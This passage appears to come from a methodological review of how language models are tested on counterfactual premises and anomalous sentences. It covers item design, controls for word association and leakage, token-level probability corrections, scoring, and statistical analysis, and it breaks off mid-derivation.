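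The test items are less natural than the original sentences. Ferguson and Sanford's premise has a sensible consequence, since vegetarian cats might well be cheaper to keep, but it is not clear why people would love them, as the adapted version says. Few people would write "feed cats with cabbages" either. One example in Li and colleagues' appendix reads "If cats were greens, families would feed them with cabbages". *Greens* probably came from a list of things that cats might like and was put after the wrong verb. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their templates made the sentences less natural and limited their complexity.

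The template set also lacks the balanced premise from Ferguson and Sanford's second experiment, in which *vegetarians* appears in the real-world passage too. In the templates, *vegetarians* appears only after *if* and *carnivores* only after *because*, so a model could choose the right food both times by word association alone. The small set seems to have the same weakness, because its published example follows the third experiment, which used unbalanced premises again.

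Li and colleagues dealt with association in two further tests. In the first, they kept the vegetarian premise but continued with "In reality, families feed cats with". The right answer is now *fish*, although *vegetarians* still favours *cabbages*. In the second, they replaced the cats with *pets*, whose diet a model can't know in advance. Each item ends with "In fact, people feed the pets with", and the right answer depends on the premise:

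- "If the pets were vegetarians": *fish*
- "Because the pets are vegetarians": *cabbages*

Almost the only difference is the grammar that marks the first premise as false. This test has its own small set of 96 sentences, adapted from Ferguson's experiments with passages like the one about Joanne's umbrella. It also has a larger set of 12,960 sentences built from templates.

The small set for this last test also shows how templates can remove competing cues. In one item, Helen would be in credit if she had received her student loan, and she is *worried* or *happy* when she checks her bank balance. Loans and bank balances are associated with both feelings, so association does little to favour either word. In the template items, *vegetarians* always favours *cabbages*. Li and colleagues think this difference explains why GPT-3 did better on the small set than on the large one.

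### Controls that matter for a model

Word frequency matters more for Li and colleagues' score than for the main comparison in the reading experiments. Ferguson and Sanford could compare the same word, *carrots*, after different premises, whereas the score compares *cabbages* with *fish*, a much more common word. To measure the advantage that words like *fish* already had, Li and colleagues also gave the models the second sentence without any premise. On the template items, the five models preferred the *cabbages*-type word in 15% to 47% of cases, depending on the model. A score of 50% after the vegetarian premise would therefore be a large change for one model and almost none for another.

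Ferguson and Sanford matched words by their number of letters. For a language model, the number of tokens in a word matters more, because the word's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities.

A researcher can control for association by matching how closely the two endings relate to the rest of the text. Glenberg and Robertson balanced their endings this way. In one of their items, Marissa has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with *leaves* or *water*, and only the leaves would work as a pillow. A model can't choose correctly by association here, but the item doesn't test what a model does when the wrong ending is more closely associated with the text.

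Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, made association and possibility conflict. They took sentences from a human study by Vega-Mendoza and colleagues and sorted the endings of "The cure for the disease was discovered by the":

| Event | Ending related to the context | Unrelated ending |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | *doctor* | none |
| Unlikely | *patient* | *guest* |
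| Impossible | *medication* | *stamp* |

Comparing *guest* with *stamp* tests whether a model distinguishes possible from impossible events when neither word is strongly associated with the rest of the sentence. Comparing *guest* with *medication* tests this when the impossible ending, *medication*, has the stronger association. Each comparison used 154 English pairs, and a similar Mandarin set had 57. The pairs recombined existing endings, so they required no new sentences.

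The distance between a cue and the critical word is easy to overlook. In Ferguson and Sanford's second experiment, 17 words separate *vegetarians* from *carrots* after the false premise, but only 8 after the balanced real-world premise. If nearby words influence a model more, the association with *vegetarians* would raise the probability of *carrots* more in the real-world passage. The control is therefore less balanced than it appears, but it is still useful because this difference would work against the effect of the false premise.

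Li and colleagues found that a word's distance from the critical word probably affects GPT-3's answers. In template items such as "If the pet had loved vegetables", where the right answer is *fish*, GPT-3 preferred *fish* in 34.8% of cases. Adding "rather than meat" after *vegetables* raised this to 48.5%. Putting "instead of meat" before *vegetables* kept the meaning but moved *meat* further from the critical word, and the figure was 28.5%. This also made *vegetables* the more recent food word, so order changed along with distance.

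Cloze probability is the hardest control to extend to new sentences, because measuring it requires people to complete them. Nieuwland and Martin could show that *Russia* and *America* were equally predictable in their respective contexts only because students had completed the sentences first. Human data can also be missing when researchers add a condition to an existing experiment. Liu and colleagues borrowed an experiment in which people read text-message conversations, and they added a control that restated the messages as plain sentences. They could then compare models across the two formats, but the original study had no reading times for the control.

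### Enlarging the set

A few dozen items are often too few to tell two models apart. Liu and colleagues used human materials with at most 25 items per condition. They enlarged the sets by filling templates with pairs from existing databases: 117 pairs of a task and its usual tool, and 72 pairs of a task and its usual place. For the places, they kept only pairs that people had rated at least 5.5 out of 7 for typicality. Each critical word appeared once in an informative context and once in an uninformative one, so that word length and frequency were the same in both. The results on this set largely agreed with those on the original sentences.

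Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023), in *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, compared test items made from templates with items written by a language model. They started from Ettinger's 18 pairs of sentences like "A robin is a bird" and "A robin is not a tree". They made 770 pairs by filling the same sentence frames from published lists of categories. They also gave GPT-3 an instruction with four examples and asked for more, eventually collecting 750 pairs.

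To obtain those 750 pairs, the researchers generated 12,000 sentences and rejected 87.5% of them. Most of the rejects were duplicates, and a few were wrong, such as "A flower is a rose". The GPT-3 set was more varied, with 63 different critical words compared with 23 in the template set. But when two people completed 100 sentences from each set, they supplied the intended word 58.5% of the time for the template sentences and 45.5% of the time for the GPT-3 sentences.

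Sentences like the one about the waitress were harder to generate. Shivagunde and colleagues generated these with GPT-3 alone and discarded 68% of its output, including "The camper reported which book the girl had eaten". For the 750 pairs they kept, the two people supplied the intended word only 10% of the time and agreed with each other hardly more often than chance. GPT-3's own first guess was the intended word in 7.7% of cases. Shivagunde and colleagues found it striking that GPT-3 could write these items but not solve them. The human results suggest that many of the items had no single expected answer.

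More recent projects give the generating model stricter instructions. For *STRUCTURALCOST* (2026), a set of sentences for reading-time experiments, researchers asked a Llama model for all six versions of an item at once, with the same subject and verb and as many shared words as possible. They then checked each item by hand for plausibility, predictability and length. *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance* (2025) used a prompt that required sets of four sentences whose critical difference was a single word. Generating all versions of an item together keeps them parallel, which is difficult to achieve by matching separate sentences afterwards.

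Hand-written items remain common where quality matters more than number. *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian grammar test, has about ten hand-written pairs for each construction, and at least 50 native speakers judged each pair. For every ten hand-written pairs, the Dutch equivalent adds 90 that were generated partly automatically and then checked by people. This mixed approach also suits counterfactual sentences, because the hand-written items provide a standard for the rest. If a model behaves differently on the two parts, as GPT-3 did with Li and colleagues' sets, the researcher has to find out why before trusting the larger one.

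### Published sentences in training data

The cat passage was published in 2008, so it may be in the training data of models trained on web text. Some test sentences certainly are in training data. *WinoWhat* (2025) cites evidence that many Winograd sentences, which are puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, appear in web text used for training. It also cites a study in which accuracy fell considerably when researchers reduced this overlap.

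Oh, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *The Inverse Scaling Effect of Pre-Trained Language Model Surprisal*, searched two training collections for the texts of five reading-time studies. The larger collection had about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). For each passage, they found the longest stretch that also occurred in the collection. Most overlaps were short. Only one of the five sets of texts, made up of short extracts from news, magazines and fiction, had passages that appeared whole in both collections, and most of those occurred fewer than ten times. The search could not find passages with slightly different wording. To test the effect of severe leakage, they also trained three models on the reading texts themselves. Surprisal then predicted reading times less well, especially in the larger models.

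These were mostly ordinary texts, and the effect of leakage is harder to predict for experimental items. An article about the cat sentences prints both *carrots* and *fish* after the same premise, so memorising the passage could raise the probability of both. That might make an anomaly look smaller to a researcher measuring surprisal. But the article also explains which word fits, which could have the opposite effect.

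Where the training text is public, researchers can search it for test items. *Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) describes a search of the training data for OLMo 2, an open model, for runs of 13 words from each test entry. Matching a shorter sentence is poor evidence that the model was trained on the item, since a sentence like "The man is asleep" will appear in any large collection. "Families would feed cats with cabbages" is also too short to search for alone, but with its premise it comes to 14 words, which is long enough. Researchers still have to read each match, because a text may contain the question without the answer or resemble the item only by accident, as *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports from work with another search tool.

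When a model's training data is secret, low surprisal is weak evidence that the model has memorised a sentence. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (2025) compared sentences that had and had not leaked into a training collection, and found that the models' average surprisal was very similar for both. Any difference could also have arisen because one group of sentences was more predictable to begin with.

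*RuBLiMP* (2024), a Russian set of minimal pairs, tries to exclude sentences that language models saw in training, using a method that looks only at the least probable words in a sentence. Text from the training data should contain fewer very improbable words, so *RuBLiMP* leaves out a sentence if even its least probable words are suspiciously probable for any of 25 models. It applies this check to the grammatical sentence of each pair. A test with anomalous sentences would likewise need to check the ordinary sentence of each pair, because a sentence with a deliberately unexpected word will look new to this method even if the model has memorised it.

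The simplest remedy for memorisation is to write new items. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) repeated a study of how people judge rule violations, using examples that were not online before the models' training ended. It argues that if people and models respond to the new examples as they did to the old ones, memorisation alone can't explain the match. Template items are a weaker safeguard, since a model that has memorised the sentence about cats may also do well on the one about lions. New items can also enter training data once researchers publish them.

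### Languages that need not mark counterfactuals

Translation creates a different problem. English uses the verb form to mark a premise as false, as in "if it had rained today". Li and colleagues point out that a Chinese conditional can mean either this or "if it rains today". The original cat item still works in translation because readers know that cats are not vegetarians. The item about pets does not, because only the verb form showed that the pets really eat something else.

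A researcher could first state that the pets eat meat, but the word *meat* would then make *fish* more likely by association, and the item would no longer test whether the model understands the conditional. Impossible events are easier to carry over. In one of Michaelov and colleagues' Mandarin sentences, a student *baffled* a maths problem, which is as impossible in Mandarin as in English.

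## Scoring a model on the items

The researcher records the log probability that a left-to-right model gives the critical word after the preceding text. For "Families could feed their cat a bowl of", the researcher does this for *carrots* and *fish* under both premises, so each item yields four numbers. It is difficult to compute these numbers correctly for awkward words and to combine them so that they show the effect of the premise.

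### Words made of several tokens

*Fish* is probably common enough to be a single token, but a model might split *cabbages* into *cabb* and *ages*. The probability of the word in a context C is then a product:

$$P(\text{cabbages} \mid C) = P(\text{cabb} \mid C) \times P(\text{ages} \mid C, \text{cabb})$$

A word's surprisal is therefore the sum of the surprisals of its pieces. If the two pieces of *cabbages* had probabilities of 1/64 and 1/2, the word's surprisal would be 6 + 1 = 7 bits.

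In the GPT models and many others, a token includes the space before it but not the space after it, so the token for *fish* doesn't show whether the word is finished. Its probability also covers any longer word that starts with the same token, such as *fishcakes*. *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound* (Oh and Schuler, 2024) illustrates this with "I was a mat in France" and "I was a matron in France". GPT-2 splits *matron* into *mat* and *ron*, so the usual calculation can never give *matron* a higher probability than *mat*, although only *matron* makes sense. Part of the oddness of *mat* shows up in the probability of the next word, *in*, because the model gives *ron* a high probability at that point.

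The solution is to include the probability that the word ends:

$$P(\text{word} \mid C) = P(\text{tokens} \mid C) \times \frac{P(\text{new word next} \mid C, \text{word})}{P(\text{new word next} \mid C)}$$

Suppose the *fish* token has a probability of 0.125 and the model gives a 10% chance that the word will continue. If a new word was certain to start after *bowl of*, the corrected probability of *fish* is 0.125 × 0.9, or about 0.11. When the critical word ends the sentence, the researcher also has to count a full stop as the end of a word.

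Pimentel and Meister independently derived the same correction in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word* (2024). They repeated two earlier analyses with it and found that the numbers changed but the conclusions held. The correction matters most where the model gives high probability to a punctuation mark that is missing, because it moves the resulting surprisal back to the preceding word. Oh and Schuler found that, in sentences that mislead readers about their structure, the correction reduced the slowdown predicted for the words just after the critical word.

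### Whole sentences

Instead of scoring only the critical word, a researcher can add up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the sentence:

$$\log P(\text{sentence}) = \sum_i \log P(t_i \mid t_1 \ldots t_{i-1})$$

Michaelov and colleagues compared impossible and unlikely events in this way. For a left-to-right model, the text before the critical word contributes equally to both sentences' scores, so any difference comes from the critical word and what follows it. If only a full stop follows, the two methods give almost the same answer. Otherwise the sum also reflects any low probabilities the model assigns to later words, as total reading time partly reflects people's difficulty with those words.

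To correct for sentence length, some researchers divide the sum by the number of tokens. This can change which sentence scores higher. For example, if a 10-token sentence has a total of −40 and an 11-token sentence has a total of −41, the first is more probable, but the second has the better average (−3.7 against −4.0). An extra token that is easy to predict lowers the total but raises the average.

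Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych (2026), in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models*, scored 19 models on 1,444 minimal pairs by total probability and by the average per token. In Ukrainian, the form of a name used to address someone averages about half a token more than the ordinary form. On pairs testing this form, averaging raised the models' preference for the correct version from 15% to 32%, and from 56% to 95% for one model trained further on Ukrainian. But it lowered scores on the other five types of pair, so neither method is better in general. Reporting both makes sense when the critical words differ in their number of tokens.

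A low sentence probability also doesn't show what is wrong with the sentence. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, replaced "cold water" in "John was craving a glass of cold water" with *cold tears*, *cold laptops* or *water cold*. In all eight models they tested, endings like *cold laptops* raised surprisal more than the ungrammatical word order did. Endings like *cold tears* raised it about as much as the ungrammatical order in seven models and more in the eighth. A researcher can therefore attribute a difference in probability to an impossible event only if the sentences being compared are equally grammatical and otherwise well matched.

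### The equivalent for masked models

A masked model can score a final critical word directly, since the researcher can replace it with a blank. Scoring a whole sentence is harder because the model doesn't produce it from left to right. *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) describes the usual substitute. The researcher hides one token at a time, records the log-probability of the correct token given all the others, then adds these up. The sum is called a pseudo-log-likelihood because it isn't the logarithm of a true sentence probability.

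The text that two sentences share no longer cancels out when their scores are compared. When the model fills in *vegetarians*, it can use the later word *carrots* or *fish*, so the score for the premise also depends on the food.

Split words cause trouble here too. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, give the example of *souvenir*, which BERT splits into *so*, *uven* and *ir*. Each piece is easy to guess when the other two are visible, so an unlikely word gets a high score. *Carnivore*, which matters for the cat items, has the same problem. Kauf and Ivanova solve this by also hiding the rest of the word whenever the model predicts one of its pieces. On the *BLiMP* grammar pairs, this raised the score of one version of RoBERTa, a successor of BERT, from 85.4% to 86.7%. The effect was small because those pairs are closely matched and most words in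 ordinary English text are single tokens.

*Dual-objective Language Models* (2025) uses a looser version that hides either one token or six in a row and keeps whichever setting works better on each task. Choosing the setting after seeing the scores gives the model a slight advantage, so a test with anomalous sentences should choose it beforehand.

### Combining the four numbers

Li and colleagues reported the share of items in which a model prefers the *cabbages*-type word. This measure is easy to understand, but it doesn't show how strong each preference is. It also doesn't separate the effect of the premise from any preference the model would have without it, such as one for the more common word.

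One way to correct for word frequency is to subtract a word's surprisal in context from its overall surprisal, which reflects only how rare the word is. The result depends on where the frequencies come from, as Hopton, Re and colleagues (2026) show in *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics*. After "The soup was seasoned with", a multilingual model gave *salt* a surprisal of 2.96 and *coriander* 8.58. With frequencies from a standard word list, the subtraction gave 11.7 for *salt* and 11.5 for *coriander*, so by this measure the two words fitted the context about equally well. With frequencies estimated from text that the model itself had generated, the results were 16.7 and 22.9, so *coriander* fitted much better.

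A researcher can also count only the items that the model gets right after both premises. A model that always prefers *fish* scores 50% if the researcher averages over the two premises, but zero on this stricter measure, where guessing would give 25%. On the 32 original items, BERT chose the right word 15 times after the false premise and 18 times after the real one, but only 3 times after both. So in 27 of the 32 items, BERT chose the same word after both premises.

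A third score keeps the sizes of the preferences. It measures how far the premise moves the balance between the two words:

$$D = \left[\log_2 \frac{P(\text{carrots} \mid \text{false})}{P(\text{fish} \mid \text{false})}\right] - \left[\log_2 \frac{P(\text{carrots} \mid \text{real})}{P(\text{fish} \mid \text{real})}\right]$$

Each bracket equals log *P*(carrots) minus log *P*(fish) after one premise, so D is a difference of differences. The probabilities in this table are invented:

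| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Real premise: *P*(carrots), *P*(fish) | 1/512, 1/8 | 1/32, 1/8 |
| Log difference | −9 − (−3) = −6 bits | −5 − (−3) = −2 bits |
| False premise: *P*(carrots), *P*(fish) | 1/32, 1/16 | 1/2, 1/16 |
| Log difference | −5 − (−4) = −1 bit | −1 − (−4) = +3 bits |
| D | −1 − (−6) = 5 bits | +3 − (−2) = 5 bits |

Model A prefers *fish* after both premises, so it gets the counterfactual item wrong. Model B gets the item right after both. Yet the false premise multiplies the odds of *carrots* against *fish* by 32 in both models. They differ only in a standing preference, because model B is 4 bits more favourable to *carrots* whatever the premise. A standing preference of *k* bits adds *k* to both brackets, and the subtraction removes it:

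$$(x + k) - (y + k) = x - y$$

The same subtraction removes the effects of word frequency and the number of tokens, as long as both are the same after the two premises. It can't remove the effect of word association, so D can be positive just because *vegetarians* appears only in the false premise. D is also the same whether a probability rises from one in a million to 32 in a million or from 1/64 to 1/2, so researchers should report the probabilities as well as D.

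### What 32 items can show

The text-davinci-003 version of GPT-3 preferred the right word after the false premise in 22 of the 32 original items, or 69%. The 95% confidence interval (a Wilson interval, which suits percentages from small samples) runs from about 51%, barely above chance, to 82%. If GPT-3 had been guessing, it would have scored at least this far from the expected 16, in either direction, about 5% of the time. With 21 correct, the figure would be 11%. Li and colleagues tested five models, and if all five had guessed independently, the best would have scored 22 or more about 12% of the time.

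The same items provide much stronger evidence when the researcher compares the model's preferences on each item after the two premises. GPT-3 was right in 26 items after the real premise and in 16 after both premises. These figures imply that its preference changed in the right direction in 16 items and in the wrong direction in none. McNemar's test, which Babarytskyi and colleagues use for paired results like these, counts only the items that changed. If the premise made no difference, changes in both directions would be equally likely, and all 16 would go the same way only about three times in 100,000. BERT's preference changed in the right direction in three items and in the wrong direction in two. A small set can show clearly that a premise affects a model's preference, even when it leaves the model's accuracy very uncertain.

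More answers don't always mean more evidence. Michaelov and colleagues tested 35 models on 154 English pairs, which gives 5,390 answers to each comparison, but if one model gets a pair wrong, others probably will too. Li and colleagues' thousands of template items also share most of their words. Mixed-effects regression accounts for this overlap. It predicts each answer from the condition, whose effect researchers want to measure, and adds an adjustment, called a random intercept, for each item and each model. Random intercepts allow some items to be harder and some models to be better overall. Researchers use a logistic version of the regression for right and wrong answers, as Michaelov and colleagues did, and a linear version for surprisal, as Leivada and colleagues did. Random intercepts alone assume that the condition has the same effect on every item. If the effect varies, the analysis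 also needs an adjustment to the effect itself, called a random slope, or the result will look more certain than it is.

### Asking the model for a judgement

Many researchers ask a model which sentence is better. In 2023 this often led them to underestimate models. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, used 395 pairs such as "The archer released the arrow" and "The archer released the interview". They compared the probabilities of the two endings directly, then asked the models in three ways which word was more likely to come next. They ran similar tests on grammar. Across six models from Google and OpenAI, comparing probabilities nearly always worked at least as well as asking. The more a question differed from ordinary word prediction, the less its results agreed with the probabilities. Hu and Levy concluded that a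 wrong answer to such a question does not prove that a model lacks the knowledge.

*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) later tested 21 open models on pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Comparing probabilities was more accurate than asking questions in models with fewer than 70 billion parameters, but less accurate in larger ones. The two methods aren't interchangeable, because they often disagreed about individual pairs. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only about 0.25. A model's answers also predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a nearly identical model.

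Asking the model a question can work much better than comparing probabilities when the sentences are unlike anything the model would normally write. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (Pasternak, 2026) tested 17 instruction-trained models on emphasis. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", the answer "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR" is natural and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" is not. Probabilities favoured the right sentence more often than chance in every model, but asking some of the larger models to choose between the two sentences worked far better, and the best result was 95.3%.

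Pasternak thinks this happens because these models rarely add emphasis unprompted, which makes both sentences improbable and the comparison between them less reliable. To test this, Pasternak marked the emphasis with random symbols instead of capitals or bold type. Both methods became less accurate, but accuracy fell more for probabilities. The number of cases in which a choice question clearly beat probabilities rose from 5 to 12. Anomalous sentences might cause the same problem, since a model trained as an assistant seldom writes nonsense. Pasternak suggests testing nonsensical and false sentences next.

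A question also brings in a preference for one answer position. The usual remedy is to ask twice with the sentences in opposite orders and add up the evidence. The model has judged the pair correctly if

$$\log \frac{P(\text{A} \mid \text{good sentence is A})}{P(\text{B} \mid \text{good sentence is A})} + \log \frac{P(\text{B} \mid \text{good sentence is B})}{P(\text{A} \mid \text{good sentence is B})} > 0$$

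A constant preference for the letter A raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cancels, just as the preference for *carrots* did.

Ten of the 19 models that Babarytskyi and colleagues tested gave the same letter in both orders for more than 95% of pairs. Another, a base model with 12 billion parameters, chose the same sentence in both orders only 19% of the time, yet scored 84.6% when they averaged the two orders. They attribute this score to the model's preference for one position. But averaging removes a constant preference, so the model's probabilities probably did contain information about the grammar, which the preference would have hidden from a researcher who saw only the letters.

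Some items require asking the model a question because the competing interpretations share the same word. *Leveraging Human Production-Interpretation Asymmetries to Test LLM Cognitive Plausibility* (2025) points out that after a sentence about John and Bill, the probability of *he* doesn't show which man the word refers to. For the cat items, either word probabilities or questions work, and the choice depends on the human data used for comparison. Word probabilities are the natural counterpart of reading times and the N400, although converting them into milliseconds takes another step. Answers to questions are closer to plausibility ratings.

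### Instruction training and reasoning

A base model's probabilities estimate how often a word follows a context in its training text. Further training changes their meaning because it rewards useful answers rather than likely text. Michaelov and colleagues therefore used only base models, because they wanted to know whether knowledge of the world affects prediction, not whether a model can answer questions about the world.

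Instruction training often makes a model slightly less accurate when it is scored by sentence probability. Babarytskyi and colleagues tested six models in both base and instruction-trained versions, and five were less accurate after the training. The largest drop was from 68% to 58%, in a model with one billion parameters. But of all the models they tested, only instruction-trained ones answered consistently enough for their answers to be useful.

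The GPT-3 model that Li and colleagues tested was text-davinci-003. Hu and Levy note that OpenAI had given it extra training with example answers and reinforcement learning. The other four models had no such training and were also much smaller, so GPT-3's better scores could come from its size, its extra training or both.

Many recent models also write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. The probability of the answer then depends on the reasoning *r* that the model happened to produce:

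$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) = \sum_r P(r \mid \text{question})\,P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}, r)$$

The overall probability of an answer is a sum over every possible chain of reasoning, which is impractical to compute, so the practical method is to ask the same question many times and count the answers. The probability of *fish* at the end of a single run is not very informative, because the model may already have written that the answer is *fish*. Reasoning lets the model work out what vegetarian cats would eat before it chooses a word, so its answers are comparable to the judgements people make when they have time to think, but not to their responses in the first 400 milliseconds after reading *carrots*.

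### When a provider withholds probabilities

Hu and Levy report that in 2023 OpenAI stopped providing the probabilities of arbitrary words for one of its GPT-3.5 models. Song and colleagues note that most commercial models don't provide them at all. The most reliable solution is to run the test on an open model, but the results then apply only to that model.

A researcher can ask a closed model to choose between two sentences, repeating the question many times in both orders. This shows how often the model chooses each sentence, but an extreme preference for one position can hide any preference between the sentences.

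Another method is to sample many continuations of the same text and count how often each word appears. The settings must leave the model's probabilities unchanged, since many services let users make likely words even likelier. Counting works for common continuations but poorly for anomalies. If *carrots* has a true probability of 1/512, it will appear about twice on average in a thousand continuations, but about one in seven sets of a thousand won't contain it at all, making the estimated surprisal infinite. Hopton and colleagues prove that even when a sampled probability is correct on average, the surprisal calculated from it is too high on average, and that this error shrinks as the estimate becomes more precise.

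In *To Words and Beyond*, Clark, Arriaga and colleagues (2026) asked models directly how many milliseconds an average reader would spend on each word. When the models were given no examples, their answers were almost unrelated to times from self-paced reading but accounted for 27% of the variation in first-pass times from eye-tracking. After fine-tuning on 303 sentences with real reading times, the closed model GPT-4o-mini reached 57%, but the same training made the estimates of two open models worse. The texts were ordinary news articles, in which a word's length and frequency already predict much of its reading time, so the results don't show whether a model could estimate the few dozen milliseconds that an anomaly adds to the same word.

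## Testing models on false premises and fictional stories

Li and colleagues tested GPT-3 and the smallest versions of GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and MPNet (a masked model like BERT and RoBERTa). All five are now obsolete, but the three experiments are still the most careful attempt to find out whether a model that gives the right word after a false premise has used the premise's meaning or only the individual words in it.

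### Vegetarian cats

The first experiment used the cat sentences and others like them. The table shows the percentage of items where each model gave the *carrots*-type word a higher probability than the *fish*-type word. A good model would have high percentages after the false premise and low ones elsewhere. "Both right" is the percentage of items where the model chose correctly after both premises, and guessing would give 25%.

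| Model | Original items: no premise | Real premise | False premise | Both right | Template items: no premise | Real premise | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 40.6 | 34.4 | 53.1 | 18.8 | 31.5 | 29.5 | 53.7 |
| GPT-3 | 18.7 | 18.8 | 68.8 | 50.0 | 14.7 | 2.5 | 71.3 |
| BERT | 31.2 | 43.8 | 46.9 | 9.4 | 35.2 | 14.3 | 34.2 |
| RoBERTa | 21.9 | 21.9 | 53.1 | 31.3 | 47.2 | 26.5 | 61.4 |
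| MPNet | 21.9 | 21.9 | 50.0 | 28.1 | 36.6 | 15.6 | 66.9 |

On the original items, the false premise raised GPT-3's preference for the *carrots*-type word by 50 percentage points. Three of the other four models also responded to the premise, although all four ended up close to the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply that replacing the real premise with the false one changed GPT-2's choice in the right direction in 6 of the 32 items, MPNet's in 9 and RoBERTa's in 10. None of the three changed its choice in the wrong direction in any item. If the premise made no difference, six changes out of six would go the same way only about 3% of the time, and nine out of nine less than 1% of the time. In most items, however, the three models' response to the premise was too weak to change their original choice.

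BERT is the exception. On the original items, its preference for the *carrots*-type word rose after both the true and the false premise. On the template items, the false premise did not change this preference, and the true premise lowered it by 21 points. BERT's apparent sensitivity to the false premise on the templates therefore comes entirely from the effect of the true premise, which mentions carnivores.

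After the false premise, RoBERTa and MPNet did better on the templates, where word association gave them more help, than on the original items. Li and colleagues note that the link between the premise and the critical word is more obvious in the templates, where *vegetarians* leads to *cabbages*, than in the original items, where *language skills* leads to *talk*.

### Back to reality

The second experiment uses "In reality" to return to the facts, so *fish* is the right word. A model that relies on the word *vegetarians* should still prefer *cabbages*.

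On the template items, GPT-3's preference for *cabbages* fell from 71.3% to 28.0%. It fell by only 2 to 9 points in GPT-2, RoBERTa and MPNet, which all still preferred *cabbages* as the food for real cats more than half the time, and it rose by 5 points in BERT. This is good evidence that the four smaller models were mostly following word association in the first experiment. Word association also affected GPT-3, since 28.0% is almost twice its figure without a premise.

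The original items separate the models less clearly. GPT-3's choices of the *carrots*-type word fell from 22 to 18 out of 32, so it still chose the word that fits the supposed world in more than half of the items. RoBERTa's fell slightly more, from 17 to 12.

Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 did better on the templates because the misleading word is further from the critical word in them. Their examples don't clearly support this, because the comparison depends on which word one treats as the misleading one. In the template item, ten words separate *vegetarians* from the food. In the original item they print, 20 words separate *language skills* from *talk*, but *say*, which also suggests talking, is only seven words away from *talk*.

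### Pets with an unknown diet

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes premises that contradict a model's stored knowledge from premises that add new information. The premise about cats contradicts a stored fact, while the premise about pets in the third experiment adds new information. Only the grammar of the pet premise shows what the pets really eat.

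The table shows how often each model preferred the *fish*-type word. A model should prefer it often after *if* and seldom after *because*. The table covers 24 original items, with pairs such as *worried* and *happy* in place of the two foods.

| Model | Original items: no premise | *If* | *Because* | Both right | Template items: no premise | *If* | *Because* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 33.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 0 | 72.6 | 35.8 | 32.2 |
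| GPT-3 | 50.0 | 62.5 | 33.3 | 29.2 | 73.8 | 47.6 | 32.2 |
| BERT | 50.0 | 45.8 | 33.3 | 12.5 | 71.5 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| RoBERTa | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 4.1 | 72.5 | 35.7 | 31.3 |
| MPNet | 62.5 | 37.5 | 33.3 | 4.2 | 68.5 | 41.4 | 32.3 |

On the templates, all five models preferred *fish* about 70% of the time when there was no premise. Adding "If the pets were vegetarians" lowered that preference in every model, by between 18 and 37 points, even though the premise gives a reader no reason to switch from *fish* and arguably a further reason to choose it. The mention of vegetarians influenced the models more than the grammar that marked it as false.

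GPT-3 still distinguished the two sentences better than the other models did. Its preference for *fish* was 15 points higher after *if* than after *because*, compared with 9 points for MPNet and less than 5 for the rest. On the original items, GPT-2 chose the same word after *if* and *because* in all 24 cases. GPT-3 changed its choice in the right direction in seven items and in the wrong direction in none, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time. But it kept the same word in the other 17, so its sensitivity to the difference between *if* and *because* was limited.

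Li and colleagues' idea that GPT-3 did better on the original items because competing cues cancel out there doesn't hold up in their own follow-up tests. They took template items without a strong initial preference and added a cue for *fish* to both versions:

| Premise | *If*: prefers *fish* | *Because*: prefers *fish* | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| the pet (had) loved vegetables | 34.8 | 27.3 | 7.5 |
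| the pet (had) loved vegetables rather than meat | 48.5 | 47.0 | 1.5 |
| instead of meat, the pet (had) loved vegetables | 28.5 | 33.8 | −5.3 |

Adding *rather than meat* raised the preference for *fish* more after *because* than after *if*, so the difference almost disappeared. With *instead of meat*, the difference reversed, and GPT-3 chose *fish* more often after *because*, where the pet really loved vegetables. A model that understood what *if* implies here would not have been misled by the position of *meat*.

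Verb forms mattered more than the phrase "In fact". Changing "people feed the pet" to "people would feed the pet" keeps the text in the supposed world and makes *cabbages* the right word. With this change, GPT-3's preference for *fish* after *if* fell from 34.8% to 14.0%. Deleting "In fact", which marks a return to the facts, left it almost unchanged at 35.5%. In the second experiment, Li and colleagues added "In reality" and changed *would feed* to *feed* at the same time, so GPT-3's large drop there may be due more to the verb than to the phrase.

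### Does knowing the facts help?

Li and colleagues report that models with a stronger initial preference for the factual word moved further from it after a false premise, though one might expect a firmly stored fact to be harder to suppose false. GPT-3 had the strongest preference for *fish* without a premise and moved furthest from it after the false premise. On the original items, all five models rank in the same order by initial preference and by shift, from GPT-3, with a rise of 50 points, to GPT-2, with a rise of 12.5.

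This is partly arithmetic, since a model that starts at 19% has more room to rise than one that starts at 41%. The order also doesn't hold on the templates, where BERT had the third-strongest preference for *fish* and the false premise didn't change that preference at all.

Li and colleagues also compared the items within each model. For each item, they measured world knowledge as log *P*(carrots) minus log *P*(fish) without a premise, and counterfactual preference as the same difference after the false premise. The correlation between the two measures ranged from 0.61 to 0.91, depending on the model and the set of items.

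As they describe it, though, this calculation would give a positive correlation even if knowledge had no effect. Call the difference without a premise *b* and the shift that the premise causes *e*. The difference after the premise is then

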